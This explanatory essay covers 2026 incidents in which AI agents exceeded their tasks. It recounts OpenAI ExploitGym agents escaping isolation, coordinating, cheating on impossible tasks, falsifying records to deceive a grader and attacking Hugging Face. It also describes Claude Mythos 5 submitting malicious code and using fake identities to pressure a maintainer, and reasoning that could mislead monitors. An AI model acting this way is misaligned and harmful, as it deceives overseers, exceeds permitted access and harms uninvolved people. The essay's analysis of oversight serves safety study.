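In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, some able to run for days, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which draws on six days of work at OpenAI's offices.

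ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of its programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and soon had a general method of producing the right answers. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a grader would also check how they got each answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about this grader. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

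Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical objections occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher. METR searched about 1,300 records of agents' work for signs that an agent had considered alerting a person. It found three to six agents that had considered it and none that had done it.

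OpenAI's staff had already intervened once. Heavy traffic from agents caused an outage on 4 July, and the company started a security investigation the next day. It paused some evaluations and moved to a fresh copy of the affected system, which erased the messages that agents had left there. OpenAI allowed experiments to restart on 7 July, and by the next day agents were communicating again. Stopping a run at the first sign of trouble therefore helps only if people also remove the cause before starting another.

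The most important kind of independence here was from the operator. For days, the agents' decisions affected another company without any human intervention. The agents had a great deal of executive autonomy, but most of their actions still served the goal OpenAI had given them, which was to get a passing score.

Some agents are harder to classify. They volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but might help the others. One accepted the permanent loss of the program it was supposed to break into, which another agent called "permadeath". In Castelfranchi's terms, these agents seem to have adopted other agents' goals at the expense of the goal their operator had set. However, one researcher pointed out to METR that their training had rewarded collaboration in certain cases. They may have been applying a trained habit where nobody wanted it, which would be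 unspecified behaviour rather than motivational autonomy.

The agents were much less independent of one another. One took over the research of an agent whose budget was running out, and at first sent about a fifth of all work assignments on the message board. Of 533 agents already using the board well before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. If each had decided independently, with a 0.1% chance of joining, the most likely number of attackers would have been zero.

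METR's investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training or a later break-in at OpenAI itself. About 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model that the investigators could not question or rerun, so they could not repeat the episode under different conditions. METR explains why impossible tasks encourage cheating, but it can't tell from one incident how often agents with solvable tasks would cheat, or how training produced the behaviour.

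The records were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to other AI agents, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacker had submitted a malicious change with an innocent description, and the agent reading the record did not make clear that the change was malicious. About 7% of the records also contained small falsified entries, which the attackers had made while testing ways to deceive the grader. The counts of messages and participants are more reliable than the account of motives, which depends on how an AI system interpreted other AI systems' reasoning.

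### The attack on a software project

Two weeks later, agents took unsanctioned actions during a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models. The agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, lists 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

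In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project that had nothing to do with the test. It then created fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, though it considered that several cases came close to causing it.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. It had not told the agent to leave real people alone, because it had not thought this necessary for a model with safety training. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task seem impossible within the rules. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because the agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

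As at OpenAI, people set the goal and the agent chose the means. AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the test while it ran. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and the institute's general security monitoring raised an alarm on 28 July. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. The software project's own rule that a maintainer must approve every change kept the malicious code out, even though the agent was trying to manipulate the maintainer.

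The 19 actions were also not independent. Most came from one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and used public messages that this agent had left.

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as invented characters in the exercise. If it had simply been misled, better information should have stopped it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI's researchers tested this.

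1. They took the record of the original run up to the moment before the model submitted the malicious code, and had the model summarise its work so far, as agents routinely do on long tasks.
2. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another program simulating the internet's responses.
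4. They also asked the model directly whether the attack was within the rules and whether it would harm a real person.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

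An explicit prohibition therefore worked much better than facts about who would suffer, but it didn't work reliably. If the true failure rate is 12%, ten such runs have a 72% chance of including at least one attack, although 25 samples are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The researchers acknowledge that operators usually put prohibitions in the instructions at the start, where a model might follow them more consistently.

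A model's actions can differ from its answers, which is a problem for anyone who tests it by asking what it would do. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause harm. The size of this gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

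The models' reasoning was not a reliable warning either. Explicit reasoning about harm to real people appeared in only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack, depending on the model. Mythos 5 often justified its actions with bad inferences. For example, it concluded that the project's maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such assistants too. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and warn that it can mislead a monitor. Anthropic had judged that, for this reason, its own monitor would probably have missed the model's behaviour in an earlier incident.

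AISI (2026) considers these findings relevant beyond testing, because people increasingly give models long tasks without supervision. But the follow-up experiments can't establish how often such an attack would happen in ordinary use. They replayed the July events in simulation, so a model's claim that its targets were simulated, which had been false in July, was now true. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it too often recognised the simulation. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but they suspect it improved partly because it noticed that it might be under evaluation. They also couldn't identify which part of Mythos 5's training was at fault without detailed information about how Anthropic trained it.

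### The case against full autonomy

Some researchers want developers not to build fully autonomous agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face argued this in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), more than a year before agents attacked the company. They argue mainly that the risks to people grow as users give an agent more control. They call an agent fully autonomous if it can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance, and they recommend systems that leave people some control.

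Both July incidents fit this argument, but it holds only if everything else is equal. An agent that can only sort holiday photographs may run unattended with little risk, while one that controls a power station could do great damage even if it asks permission twice a day. Giving up control can also make people safer. A car that brakes by itself when a child runs into the road is less dangerous than one that waits for its driver to brake.

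Under their definition, a developer can also build a fully autonomous agent without intending to. Programming agents routinely write and run code, so they fall short of full autonomy only as long as their limits work. OpenAI meant to keep its agents isolated, but they got past the limits and so, on this definition, became fully autonomous. A company that promises not to build a fully autonomous agent therefore has to make sure its limits work as well as write them down.

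Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, define the term differently, adopting Zeigler's three levels of autonomy from 1990. They call an AI system fully autonomous if it can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. Their 12 arguments against building such systems vary a good deal in strength.

Adewumi and colleagues' most serious argument is that a system able to replace its goal could adopt one that threatens humanity. They rely on Totschnig's argument that an AI system might change its goal, and on experiments in which advanced models, strongly urged to pursue a goal, tried to disable the controls on them. The experiments are better evidence that a model may resist oversight to pursue a goal than that it will choose a new one. The same is true of the July incidents, in which people had set the agents' goals. A ban on systems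 that develop their own objectives might therefore not have covered those agents. Adewumi and colleagues partly recognise this problem, since they consider autonomous weapons an existential threat even if the weapons can't set their own goals.

They also argue that designers can't remove unwanted behaviour by rewarding good results. Training rewards whatever scores well, including deception that the scoring fails to detect. In the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of agents put more effort into deceiving a grader than into their tasks, which makes this argument stronger than it was in 2025.

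The argument from past incidents is weaker. Adewumi and colleagues cite OECD figures, based on news reports, in which AI incidents stayed below 100 for about seven years and rose to more than 600 after February 2023. By then, far more people were using AI and journalists were covering it far more. The figures don't separate autonomous systems from chatbots, so they can't show that autonomy caused the rise.

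Two of the other arguments raise problems for the human oversight that Adewumi and colleagues propose. They say that people trust AI too readily and accept its decisions without checking them. If so, a person appointed to oversee an AI system may approve whatever it does. They also say that AI learns prejudice and deceit from human data, but human overseers may have these faults too. Oversight can still help, since a maintainer with ordinary human failings stopped Mythos 5. But its value depends on the conditions in which the overseer works, and Adewumi and colleagues leave these for developers and others to decide in each field.

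They object to Hooker and Kim's claim that a truly autonomous machine must be ethical, pointing out that humans are autonomous and still start wars. This doesn't refute the claim, because Hooker and Kim would reply that unethical behaviour isn't autonomous in their sense.

### When people can't check every step

Those who want more autonomy argue that human involvement slows work down. In the database example, an agent that asks about every pair of similar names would keep an employee up all night. Adewumi and colleagues reply that removing people would make them redundant and take away their sense of being useful. This is a reason to care about how people spend their time, but approving 3,000 deletions would make few employees feel more useful.

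Human reviewers also can't keep up with the volume of agent activity. The agents in the Hugging Face incident exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. At one minute each, a person would need about 29 working weeks to read them, and many made no sense without the surrounding conversation. METR concluded that it could not have done an investigation like this in the time available without AI. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million records for more incidents like its four. A first scan picked out 9.2 million records, which Claude then reviewed.

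At this scale, people choose how much to rely on one AI system to check another, rather than choosing between human review and AI autonomy. The calculation for a human reviewer also applies to an AI checker, including the doubt about whether the checker is independent of the agent. If the checker is a copy of the agent or a closely related model, it may accept the agent's faulty justifications for the same reasons the agent did.

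Other tasks are too fast or too far away for a person to approve each step. A car has to brake within a fraction of a second, and a radio signal from Earth took more than six minutes to reach the spacecraft Deep Space 1. In a 2022 article, Riesen makes a related moral case for fully autonomous weapons that reliably obey the laws of war. Adewumi and colleagues object that Riesen doesn't explain whose version of those laws the weapons should obey or how anyone would confirm that they do.

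The argument from speed and distance is strongest for narrow functions. The designers of an automatic brake know exactly what it can do, and engineers can test it thousands of times. The argument gives little support to an agent with internet access and an open-ended goal, because its operators don't have a short list of its possible actions and don't urgently need it to act within a second. In both July incidents, the agents ran for days, and the tasks would have allowed operators to require a person's approval for any contact with the outside world.

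This suggests restricting what an agent can reach instead of checking everything it does. AISI reached a similar conclusion after its incident. It is building finer network controls, meant to constrain agents while keeping tests realistic, and now requires staff to justify granting any internet access. It is also introducing monitoring that can block an action during a test. These measures don't require the agent to have good judgment, although OpenAI's experience shows that barriers can fail too. They limit an agent's reach without reducing its autonomy within those limits, which supports Feng and colleagues' view that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its abilities.

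### What developers promise and the law requires

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and completing a task. It requires models to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

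Under the last requirement, the agents in both July incidents, whose tasks were very hard or impossible, should have reported failure. Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even when its own summary included an instruction not to, so Microsoft will have to show that its models follow the code during long tasks, not only when asked about it. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it intends a revised version to guide its work from 2027.

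In November, people at AI companies argued publicly about a much larger transfer of control, to AI systems far more capable than humans. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand decision-making power to such systems, and think that in many cases it should. The article cited earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about giving AI responsibility for life-critical decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, argued for keeping people in charge. Anthropic responded that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

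Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, Newsweek reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished an AI system that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction is close to Castelfranchi's. A driverless car has executive autonomy, because the passenger chooses the destination, while a system that governed society would also choose the goals. The distinction is useful, but a company can't use it to decide which tasks an agent may complete alone. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were completing a task and had no say over how society is run.

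The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. Developers must also account for people's tendency to rely too much on automated results. The amount of oversight must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

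These duties address several weaknesses in human review, since an overseer with training and the power to stop a system is more useful than one who only clicks "approve". But the duties apply only to listed uses, which do not include general programming agents. They would probably not have applied to the July tests even in Europe, because the Act largely exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market.

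The high-risk duties also don't apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk uses in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, the day before AISI discovered what Mythos 5 was doing. As The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment postponed the duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices.
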